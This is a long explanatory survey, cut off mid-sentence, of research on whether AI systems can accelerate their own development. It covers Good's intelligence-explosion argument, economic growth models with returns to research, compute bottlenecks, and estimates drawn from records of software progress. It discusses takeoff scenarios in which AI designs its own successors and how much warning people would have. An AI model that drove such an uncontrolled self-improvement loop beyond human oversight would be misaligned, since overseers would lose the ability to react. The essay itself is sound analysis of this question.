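# How to find out whether AI can speed up its own development: theory, history, programming experience, expert judgement and experiment

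## What is being asked, and why the evidence is thin

AI research and development is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems. For most of the field's history people did all of it. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the policy institute RAND, no company has disclosed a system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, but several leading companies now report that AI generates most of their new code. Part of the effort behind each new system therefore comes from earlier systems. If the new system is also better at research, it can contribute more to the next one.

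The question is whether that loop is strong enough to keep AI progress speeding up even if the companies stopped hiring people and buying chips, or whether AI would only give research a boost, perhaps a very large one, that fades as the easy improvements run out. Two economists at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, list half a dozen ways the acceleration could die out. They find none of them overwhelming and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

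### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
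4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. An "intelligence explosion" follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

The third step is nearly a matter of definition. Good left the fourth implicit, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The fifth is a claim about how the world works, and Good simply asserted that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But better machines alone aren't enough for an explosion. A line of machines can improve forever and never get far if each improvement is smaller than the last, or it can get far but very slowly. Good has to assume that a machine able to design better machines will do so faster each time, and he offers no argument for that.

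In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls part of the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says it could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, a 10 percent gain in one generation might yield 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded over any number of generations, those gains would total no more than about 21 percent.

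Chalmers thinks the argument can survive some of this, because the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, over enough steps to reach something far beyond us. The philosopher David Thorstad is unconvinced. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and attacks only the growth assumption. He compares research to fishing a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Even a mild decline in returns becomes a large one after many rounds of self-improvement, which is the situation Good describes.

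Timing also matters, and the proportionality thesis leaves it out. Chalmers treats an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed as logically independent. Ord considers the time for one trip round the loop, which he calls the generation time, central because capability cannot become infinite at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new system takes months whoever designs it, each trip round the loop will take at least that long.

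People with quite different expectations share this doubt. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take self-sustaining growth much more seriously than Thorstad does, but they also observe that Good's explosion may not follow, either because ideas get harder to find or because some scarce input limits the loop.

### What the words mean

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. It now has several incompatible meanings. Ord uses it for any contribution by AI to better AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fade. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert uses a stricter definition in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. Models must keep producing new models, each round must bring bigger gains than the one before, and the loop must run without losing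 efficiency. Lambert accepts that models are already improving themselves, but he expects friction to prevent the other conditions from being met, hence "lossy". In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserved the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy.

These differences cause confusion. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and told readers that this process is called recursive self-improvement. A month later, Favaro and Clark published internal figures showing such a speed-up, with the typical Anthropic engineer merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet they wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." Two people who had each read only one of these pieces could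 disagree about whether recursive self-improvement had begun without disagreeing about anything that had happened at Anthropic.

Clark has since named the two senses, and Cunningham (2026) records the names in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which surveys wordings going back to Good. The "maximalist" version is a system that designs its own successor, and the "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. The least troublesome usage is the broad one, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, and those then contribute more. This usage leaves open whether the effect is weak or overwhelming.

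Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* to mean that AI progress keeps getting faster even when outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing hardware, stop growing. Self-sustaining acceleration and full automation can each occur without the other. AI could take over every research task and still make slower and slower progress if good ideas became scarce enough. Progress could also compound for years while people still chose the research directions and judged the results, which Anthropic considers the most likely future on present evidence. Some authors use "intelligence explosion" for any strong form of self-sustaining acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for models in which capability becomes infinite in finite time.

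*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and "fast" or "slow" describes how long that takes. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that world output had been doubling about every fifteen years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would bring faster growth than any in living memory. In a *software-only takeoff*, better algorithms drive progress while the stock of computing hardware stays about fixed. This kind of takeoff could be faster because it doesn't require new factories and power stations, which take years to build.

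### Why the usual sources of knowledge are weak

Nobody has watched this process run to its end. Researchers have seen only its early stage, when growth that will fade can look almost exactly like growth that won't. Ord gives the standard example, exponential growth with a small extra term that eventually stops it at a ceiling. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 percent of its ceiling and roughly triples every year. It reaches 10 percent a little over two years later, and by then its growth rate has dropped by only about a tenth. No current measurement of AI could detect that drop. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability) range from about 3.5-fold to tenfold when they cover all the methods that go into a model.

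Thorstad gives world population as an example of the same mistake. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960, fitted to the accelerating trend, projected an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Historical records are longer, but they cover research done by humans. To apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues have to combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into one quantity called research effort, and assume that every kind of effort runs into diminishing returns in the same way. In fact, returns might diminish more slowly or more quickly for AI than for humans. Human research slows down partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and Thorstad concedes that machines should cope with this far better. He adds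 that research also slows down because the easier discoveries have already been made, which new researchers can't change. Lambert argues that thousands of copies of similar models draw on the same stock of ideas, so the ten-thousandth copy may add much less than another human colleague would.

Theory cannot fill the gap, because the theories contain quantities that nobody has measured. The most important is how much research effort rises with each increase in AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on it. They also found no data on what share of research spending goes on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But outsiders cannot tell what the starting share was, and a rise from 0.01 percent to 1 percent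 would mean something very different from a rise from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

### What evidence would have to do

An observation helps only if its probability depends on whether the feedback sustains itself or fades. Good developed a measure of how far an observation should shift belief, which he called the "weight of evidence" (You On AI Field Guide, *I. J. Good*). A fact that is equally likely under both hypotheses has no weight, however surprising it is.

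Many of the best-known facts would be expected whether or not a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. Engineers would merge eight times as much code early in such an acceleration, but they would also do so if AI were clearing a backlog of easy work before slowing down. Rapidly improving models are no better as evidence on their own, because staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. That growth could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to its own development.

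A direct test would hold outside inputs fixed while algorithmic efficiency rises, and measure how the percentage growth rate of efficiency changes. If the rate falls, the process is fizzling out; if it rises, the acceleration sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, self-sustaining acceleration means that one percent more efficiency brings more than one percent more new progress. No company is going to freeze its hiring and hardware for this test, so researchers have to look for consequences they can check. They can check whether each new model raises research productivity by as much as the last one did. They can also check whether the gains reach parts of research where success is hard to verify, such as choosing a new architecture, or stay in the parts where a computer can score every attempt.

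Even a clear positive result would eventually go out of date. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the components it is good at and then stalls on the others. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already at 50 percent of the possible efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double it. A result can also depend on the scale used. Chalmers admits that his argument can hold on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of the same measure. Likewise, a graph of capability can show acceleration on one scale but not on another, so the acceleration means little unless the units mean something outside the graph.

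Researchers have studied the question in several ways. Some use mathematical models to work out the conditions under which the loop sustains itself, and estimate some of the parameters from records of past software progress. Others draw analogies with evolution, economic growth and earlier technologies to see how other accelerations began and ended. Hanson and Yudkowsky have long argued over these analogies. Programs that improve programs have existed for decades, so researchers can also check whether their gains compounded or stalled. Uplift studies measure how much more people achieve with AI than without it, and audits inside AI companies measure whether progress there has sped up, and by how much. Surveys and forecasts gather the judgement of people who may know more than they can document. Experiments would vary one input, such as the computing power available to a research team, and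 measure the effect on discovery, but most of these are still only proposals.

### How much warning there would be

How long people would have to react depends on whether AI can speed up its own development. Among the futures Anthropic sketches, governments and societies have the most time to adapt if progress stalls. In the one where AI builds its own successors, the pace depends on the supply of computing power and whatever efficiencies the AI discovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast" takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. His "moderate" one takes months or years, and years would give legislatures time to act.

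Ord worries about bigger jumps in AI's power between releases. Society has so far learned about AI's harms partly by living with moderately powerful systems, and bigger jumps would take that chance away. Waiting for proof would also leave the least time to act, because the most convincing sign of a self-sustaining acceleration would be the acceleration itself. A noisier test that produces a result a year earlier may well be more useful.

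A few companies hold much of the material for such tests. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Research acceleration* that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the laboratories. The following month, Sarma and colleagues found that no developer systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many of its improvements began as an AI's idea.

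## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Good's argument has no term for how hard the next improvement is to find. Economists have had one since 1995, when Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress in a whole economy, and most recent models of AI improving AI start from it. In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises:

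dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

(A constant usually stands in front, but it only sets the units.) The exponent λ, lambda, captures crowding. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, research needs four times the effort to go twice as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β, beta, captures the exhaustion of easy ideas. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

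growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

When β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises, unless research effort rises too. If β is 1 and the team's size stays constant, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Thorstad's analogy of an overfished pond describes the same effect.

Steady growth therefore takes ever more effort. The growth rate stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β percent for each one percent of growth in R. That ratio is the *returns to research*, r. While effort grows steadily, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles efficiency r times. If r = 2, for example, doubling cumulative research input makes AI four times as efficient.

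### Putting AI on the research team

So far R comes from outside. Now suppose AI can do everything a human AI researcher does, and a company runs as many AI researchers as its fixed stock of chips allows. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R is proportional to A. Ord traces this step back to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, and Hans Moravec, in 1999. Writing A in place of R gives:

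growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1. It falls if r < 1, and stays constant if r is exactly 1. (Ord uses the letter r for something else, the whole exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, but his r crosses 1 at the same point.)

In this model, AI progress can accelerate even though ideas get harder to find (β is positive), because each advance adds to the AI research workforce. Progress accelerates if that workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty, so the popular argument that AI progress must fizzle because ideas get harder to find fails. Good's popular argument that machines able to do the research would lead to an explosion fails too, because the growth rate declines if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the research.

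Some numbers help. With β = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this many years:

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 1.23 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Fifth doubling | 2.30 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Tenth doubling | 6.50 | 1 | 0.15 |
| First ten together | 30.3 | 10 | 4.7 |

At r = 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last. The infinite series of doublings adds up to about 5.3 years, so the model, taken literally, predicts infinite efficiency at that point. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Efficiency keeps rising and reaches a thousand times its starting level after thirty years, compared with under five years at r = 1.3. So "fizzling out" in these models means that growth slows down, and efficiency can still rise a great deal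 as it does.

Setting β to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but an r of 1.3 then requires λ = 1.3, which means two research teams achieve more than twice what one does. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.3, each doubling takes about 0.85 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes 6.8 times as long as the first doubling. So r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ.

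Ho and Whitfill, who reviewed these models for the research institute Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), point out that substituting A for R is exactly valid only if A measures how efficiently a finished model *runs*. Many estimates of A instead measure how efficiently a company can *train* a model of a given quality. For training efficiency, the substitution works only if a model's research value rises in direct proportion to the effective computing power used to train it, which nobody has shown.

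### Experiments need chips too

The equations above don't account for the experiments AI researchers have to run to test ideas for better training methods. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) splits research effort into cognitive labour, which AI can supply, and experimental compute, which stays fixed in a software-only takeoff.

The result then depends on how well one input can replace the other. Two inputs are *substitutes* if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it can't. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a company that minimizes its costs changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

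There is a decent case for either. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments because she picks more promising ideas, designs cleaner tests and learns more from small runs. But thinking harder can't replace experiments entirely, because someone eventually has to check whether the idea works.

If labour and compute are substitutes, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is still r > 1, because the extra AI researchers eventually make up for the fixed supply of chips.

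The borderline case, σ = 1, has a simple formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

research effort = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

K is experimental compute, L is labour, and ε is compute's elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises one percent. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, effort grows only as A^(1−ε), so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^((1−ε)λ−β). That rate rises only if (1−ε) × r is greater than 1. Adding labour always increases effort, but each addition increases it by less. Ho and Whitfill put ε at about two thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. At that value, eight times as many researchers only double research effort, and r has to exceed 3 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. None of their central estimates of r exceeds 3.

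If compute and research labor are complements, the available compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers are added. The acceleration can then sustain itself only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion by itself.

A ceiling can still be very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an example with σ at about 0.83, only slightly on the complements side. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold. The speed-up would be temporary. With λ and β both at 1, the growth rate would return to its starting level by the time efficiency had risen thirtyfold. People who say that compute will prevent an explosion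 may therefore be predicting the same growth path as people who expect a violent speed-up.

Economy-wide evidence suggests that research capital and research labour are complements. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between them in the United States from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications to measure output. This estimate may not hold for AI, because it averages over every industry and counts far more than chips as research capital.

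Whitfill and Wu studied four AI companies and found that whether compute can substitute for labour depends on how compute is measured. Using raw units of compute, they estimated that it is a strong substitute for labour. But when they counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they estimated that experiments and labour are almost perfect complements. The estimates differ because raw compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, while experiments near the size of the largest models have become more expensive as those models have grown.

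Under the second way of counting, better algorithms don't change the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, because they make each experiment more informative but improve the frontier model by the same proportion. This makes a software-only takeoff harder. AI could overcome the problem by becoming steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small-scale runs. Whitfill and Wu treat that skill as constant, which may be too pessimistic about what a very good AI researcher could do.

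### Three elasticities

All of this required choosing a formula for how people, AI and chips combine. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right one, and they look for a condition that doesn't depend on it. They follow a small improvement once around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each of the three links has an elasticity:

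- how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent
- how much research effort rises when AI capability rises by one percent
- the returns to research, r

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, each 1 percent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.3 percent, and r is 1.2. The initial gain then raises research effort by 0.6 percent, which can support a further efficiency gain of only 0.72 percent at an unchanged growth rate. Because this is smaller than the initial gain, the growth rate declines. If each 1 percent gain in capability raised research effort by 0.5 percent instead, the further efficiency gain would be 1.2 percent and the growth rate would rise.

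The standard model is the special case in which the first two elasticities multiply to 1. In the Cobb–Douglas version, they multiply to 1−ε. A shortage of experimental compute, human judgement or chips to run the AI researchers on lowers the second elasticity, so none of these shortages needs a separate theory. The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the product of the two elasticities, because stretching the scale so that the first doubles also halves the second.

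The condition is general, but it applies only to the present moment. Elasticities can change, and such a change would end the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. (Their rough calibration puts the product below 1 for now.) A spurt can end even if the part that AI improves has plenty of room for improvement. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Early efficiency gains in that process carry over fairly well to the total. But even if the process eventually needs no computing power, the total only halves. As the process improves, the elasticity shrinks towards zero, and a loop that once met the condition stops meeting it.

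The condition also leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in a version of the condition. In that version, progress can accelerate even when the software loop is too weak to cause acceleration alone, and the loop through chips and data could in principle cause it without better algorithms. They expect the economic loops to be slower, which is a reason to study software separately, but AI progress as a whole need not slow down when the software-only condition fails.

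### Narrow and broad capability

We have so far treated capability as one thing, but the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate depends only on the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these *narrow* capabilities, and call the ones that matter to the wider economy *broad* capabilities. An AI might become very good at making training runs cheaper while remaining mediocre at running a hospital.

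The condition for broad capability to accelerate as well has an extra term, which measures whether each further one percent of algorithmic efficiency adds as much broad capability as the last. If the gain shrinks as efficiency rises, perhaps because training data for messy practical work is missing, growth in broad capability can slow even while algorithmic progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and expect it to centre on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. They also allow for spillovers. For example, a narrow system working to improve a benchmark score might find a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help in every domain.

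Ord makes a similar point by considering the most extreme case, unlimited effective computing power. Even then, current methods might plateau in fields where no clean procedure exists for scoring the output. Some measures of AI could also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. METR's time horizon, for example, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled human. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it wouldn't necessarily be infinitely intelligent, or even match humans at everything else.

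### Faster than exponential, without the infinity

The 5.3-year date in the worked example depends as much on the formula as on the feedback. In the standard model, any acceleration leads to infinite efficiency by a definite date. Ord shows that this follows from making growth depend on a *power* of A. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A × log A, the growth rate still rises forever, but A is finite at every date.

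That would be a curiosity, except that real feedback also comes in steps, each lasting one generation time. Ord's theorem sets two exact requirements for infinite capability by a definite date: the durations of infinitely many rounds must add up to a finite total, and capability must grow without limit over those rounds. Neither can compensate for the other. He compares two loops:

- In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time, and each round multiplies A by 2^A, which is a preposterous rate of improvement. A stays finite at every date, because the sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on has no limit, so no finite time has room for infinitely many rounds.
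- In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, a hair less, and adds only 1/n to A. This one reaches infinity.

Solomonoff's toy model meets both requirements. He imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Now running twice as fast, they double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years. But the model requires new generations of hardware to arrive within days, and then within seconds.

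Suppose that, in the earlier example with r = 1.3, each doubling needs a new training run and so takes at least a month. The first twelve doublings go ahead as before and take just under five years. From the thirteenth on, efficiency doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth. Efficiency no longer becomes infinite, but it still grows roughly four-thousandfold every year. Ord expects a similar pattern, with a steady exponential at human speed, a period of rising growth rates as AI takes over the work, a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau.

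This limits what anyone can infer from data. A capability measure that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the third and so on stays finite at every date, although someone using the standard model would expect it to become infinite. Ord also argues that without strong assumptions about the formula, no finite run of measurements can confirm or rule out an explosion, because weak feedback now can become strong later. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and suggests that regulators might require companies to report how long each round of the loop takes.

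### More researchers or better ones

The standard model measures research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible and builds a model without the assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

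He divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Both improve as AI technology advances, and he shows that the acceleration can sustain itself only if both improve fast enough.

Suppose AI becomes far more efficient but can still do only 90 percent of research tasks. People can then spend all of their time on the remaining 10 percent. If every task is strictly indispensable, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however many AI researchers the company runs. If tasks can partly replace one another, the limit is higher but still finite. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the slowest sector ends up setting the overall pace.

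If capability rises while efficiency stays constant, AI can do more kinds of task, but the chips still supply the same total amount of AI work, which the company has to spread more thinly. Because the number of AI researchers never grows, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

The resulting condition has two parts. Each time cumulative research doubles, the AI workforce has to more than double, and so does the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The first part is the familiar r > 1, applied to the cost of running AI. So r > 1 is necessary in Tadepalli's model and no longer enough. (His calibration suggests that efficiency is more likely to fall short than capability.)

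In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though AI never takes over every task, provided the human share shrinks quickly enough, because people keep concentrating on the tasks that are left. This contradicts the verbal argument that a last few human tasks will always hold research back. It also means researchers can measure the speed of automation today instead of trying to estimate a date for full automation.

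Tadepalli lists gaps in his own model. It counts only the chips that run AI researchers and omits compute for experiments, perhaps the most serious bottleneck. It treats an AI that is better than every human at choosing research directions as merely more efficient at that task, which leaves out the scenario many forecasters worry about most. Within a single task, a large amount of adequate work can still replace a small amount of excellent work, so the assumption about the students and Radford remains, though in a smaller and probably more tolerable form.

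### Where the equations may have the wrong shape

Algebra can show that an argument is invalid, and has already done so for several. It can't determine the values of r, ε or σ, and small differences in them lead to opposite outcomes. In the worked example, progress accelerates self-sustainingly if r = 1.05 and gradually slows if r = 0.95. Yet if the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the second doublings differ in length by only about 25 days.

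A good estimate of r would help only if the equation it appears in is roughly right. Ho and Whitfill doubt this for three reasons besides the missing experiments.

Jones designed his equation for national economies, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A takeoff would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. A formula that fits slow growth well can be badly wrong for a takeoff, just as a straight line fits only a short enough stretch of a curve.

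The exponent λ reduces the benefit of adding researchers who work in parallel, but adding more always speeds up research further. With λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in staff immediately makes research a thousand times faster, and a trillionfold increase makes it a million times faster. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Experiments take time to finish, and some discoveries have to wait for others.

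Their last objection is that most of these models describe AI researchers becoming more numerous, whereas people's hopes and fears are about AI becoming smarter. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little. Ord similarly argues that the standard model describes an explosion of labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the standard model as something like a lower bound, since AI could always work on improving intelligence instead if that were more productive. Ho and Whitfill are less sure whether the models' returns are too low or too high. If a slightly smarter researcher is worth many ordinary ones, the true returns are higher than the models assume. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so counting it as the output would make the returns look lower.

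Cunningham and colleagues also raise a problem with A itself. The models treat an algorithmic improvement as equally useful at any scale of training, whereas past improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough computing power to exploit them, and a software-only takeoff stalls however clever the AI researchers are. But past improvements may have favoured large runs because computing power was growing fast, which gave researchers every reason to look for methods that pay off at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

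To account for the limits of parallel work, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. The reason is that a growing workforce takes on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to share out. Going from a thousand researchers to a million then only doubles the growth rate. This sharply limits the benefit of adding researchers, but the formula also leaves out the exhaustion of ideas, the main force that could make progress fade. If the number of researchers is proportional to A, the result is Ord's A × log A, in which progress always accelerates but never becomes infinite.

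The economist Phil Trammell keeps more of the original structure. Doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, since a second copy of the same discovery is nearly worthless. The gain depends on the ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, and the standard models have no separate term for that ability.

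Ho and Whitfill describe an equation that treats research effort and the existing level of software as complements, so that at any moment the current software limits how much progress additional effort can bring. This answers the five-minute objection, because a sudden influx of AI researchers speeds things up only so far, and further gains have to wait until the software has improved.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the new equation is harder to estimate. On a path of steady growth, estimating the standard model requires only one ratio, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Trammell's version adds a parameter for how quickly extra effort stops helping. Smooth historical trends contain little information about this parameter, because research effort and software quality have risen together. It would be clear from the data only if effort suddenly rose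 far ahead of software quality, which is the event people want to forecast.

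## Estimating returns from records of past software progress

If the output of research and the input to it have both grown steadily for a while, r is the output's growth rate divided by the input's. The output is usually algorithmic efficiency. The input may be the number of researchers, the papers they publish or the computing power they use. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of researchers, so r is 2.

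(The growth rates below are continuous ones, which economists prefer because they add up neatly. A rate of 0.69 means doubling every year, 1.1 means tripling, and 2.3 means growing tenfold.)

Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input is easy, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have kept unusually good records. They measured output as efficiency, meaning how little computing power Stockfish needed to play at a given strength, between 2013 and 2024. They measured input as the number of tests per day on the platform where developers try out proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the division gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of the program's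 strength, they got an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

The two answers differ because even a constant amount of research produces progress. If testing hadn't grown, dividing efficiency growth by testing growth would have given an infinite r. This method works only once progress has settled to a pace that growth in effort can sustain, and Stockfish's progress hadn't. At an r of 0.83, growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. The rest of the efficiency growth came from ideas that were still fairly easy to find and from a large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

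### Counting authors and papers

No field of AI has records like Stockfish's. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure each for output, the average time efficiency took to double. For input, they counted the people who had written papers listed in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. One output figure isn't enough to solve an equation with several unknowns, so they used a Bayesian method, which started with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it to those that fitted the record. Ho and Whitfill later used the same method with counts of papers as the input, and also applied it to language models.

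| Field | Input | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Computer vision | papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers | authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Every central estimate is above 1, the level at which a fully automated research team would sustain its own acceleration if it had enough compute for experiments. But among the AI fields, only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, and it does so narrowly.

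The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, also has the weakest support. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Erdil and colleagues derived their assumed doubling time of two years by combining the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a sentence in another paper's abstract, which says that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. The reinforcement-learning figure measures how little experience a system needs to learn a game, but a method that needs less experience doesn't necessarily need less computing power.

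The method also gives odd values for the two exponents that make up r. In all four fields that Erdil and colleagues studied this way, the central estimate of λ, the exponent for crowding, is above 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio of the exponents is still about right.

A more basic question is whether research effort, as measured, affected progress at all. Erdil and colleagues could test this for the American economy, using yearly figures for productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014. They estimated r at about 0.25, but the two series had risen so closely together that the 66 observations were only about as useful as three for telling the exponents apart. They couldn't rule out that λ was zero, meaning that extra researchers contributed nothing. They could rule it out for Stockfish. Nobody can run the test for the AI fields, which have only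 one output figure each, so the method assumes that effort drove their progress.

### How fast has efficiency grown?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* collects estimates of how long AI software has taken to double in efficiency, meaning that training a system to a fixed standard takes half as much computing power. The estimates vary widely. The doubling time for image recognition was about 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It was 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, though the game figures are rougher and cover shorter periods. For language models it was about 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

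Forethought settles on about six months for language models. The eight-month estimate is probably too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as better fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools. An estimate of 3.6 months, based on the falling cost of running models, is probably too fast because it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. According to Tadepalli, Forethought's resulting values of r range from 1 to 4.

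The collection also covers algorithms in general. In one survey, close to half of all algorithm classes had basically no improvement on large problems over several decades. People estimate r for fields with measurable progress, so their estimates may be too high for whatever kind of AI comes next.

### A calculation for one company

Papers are a strange way to measure the effort that goes into a frontier language model, since they don't count the people and chips that train it. So Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It uses four numbers:

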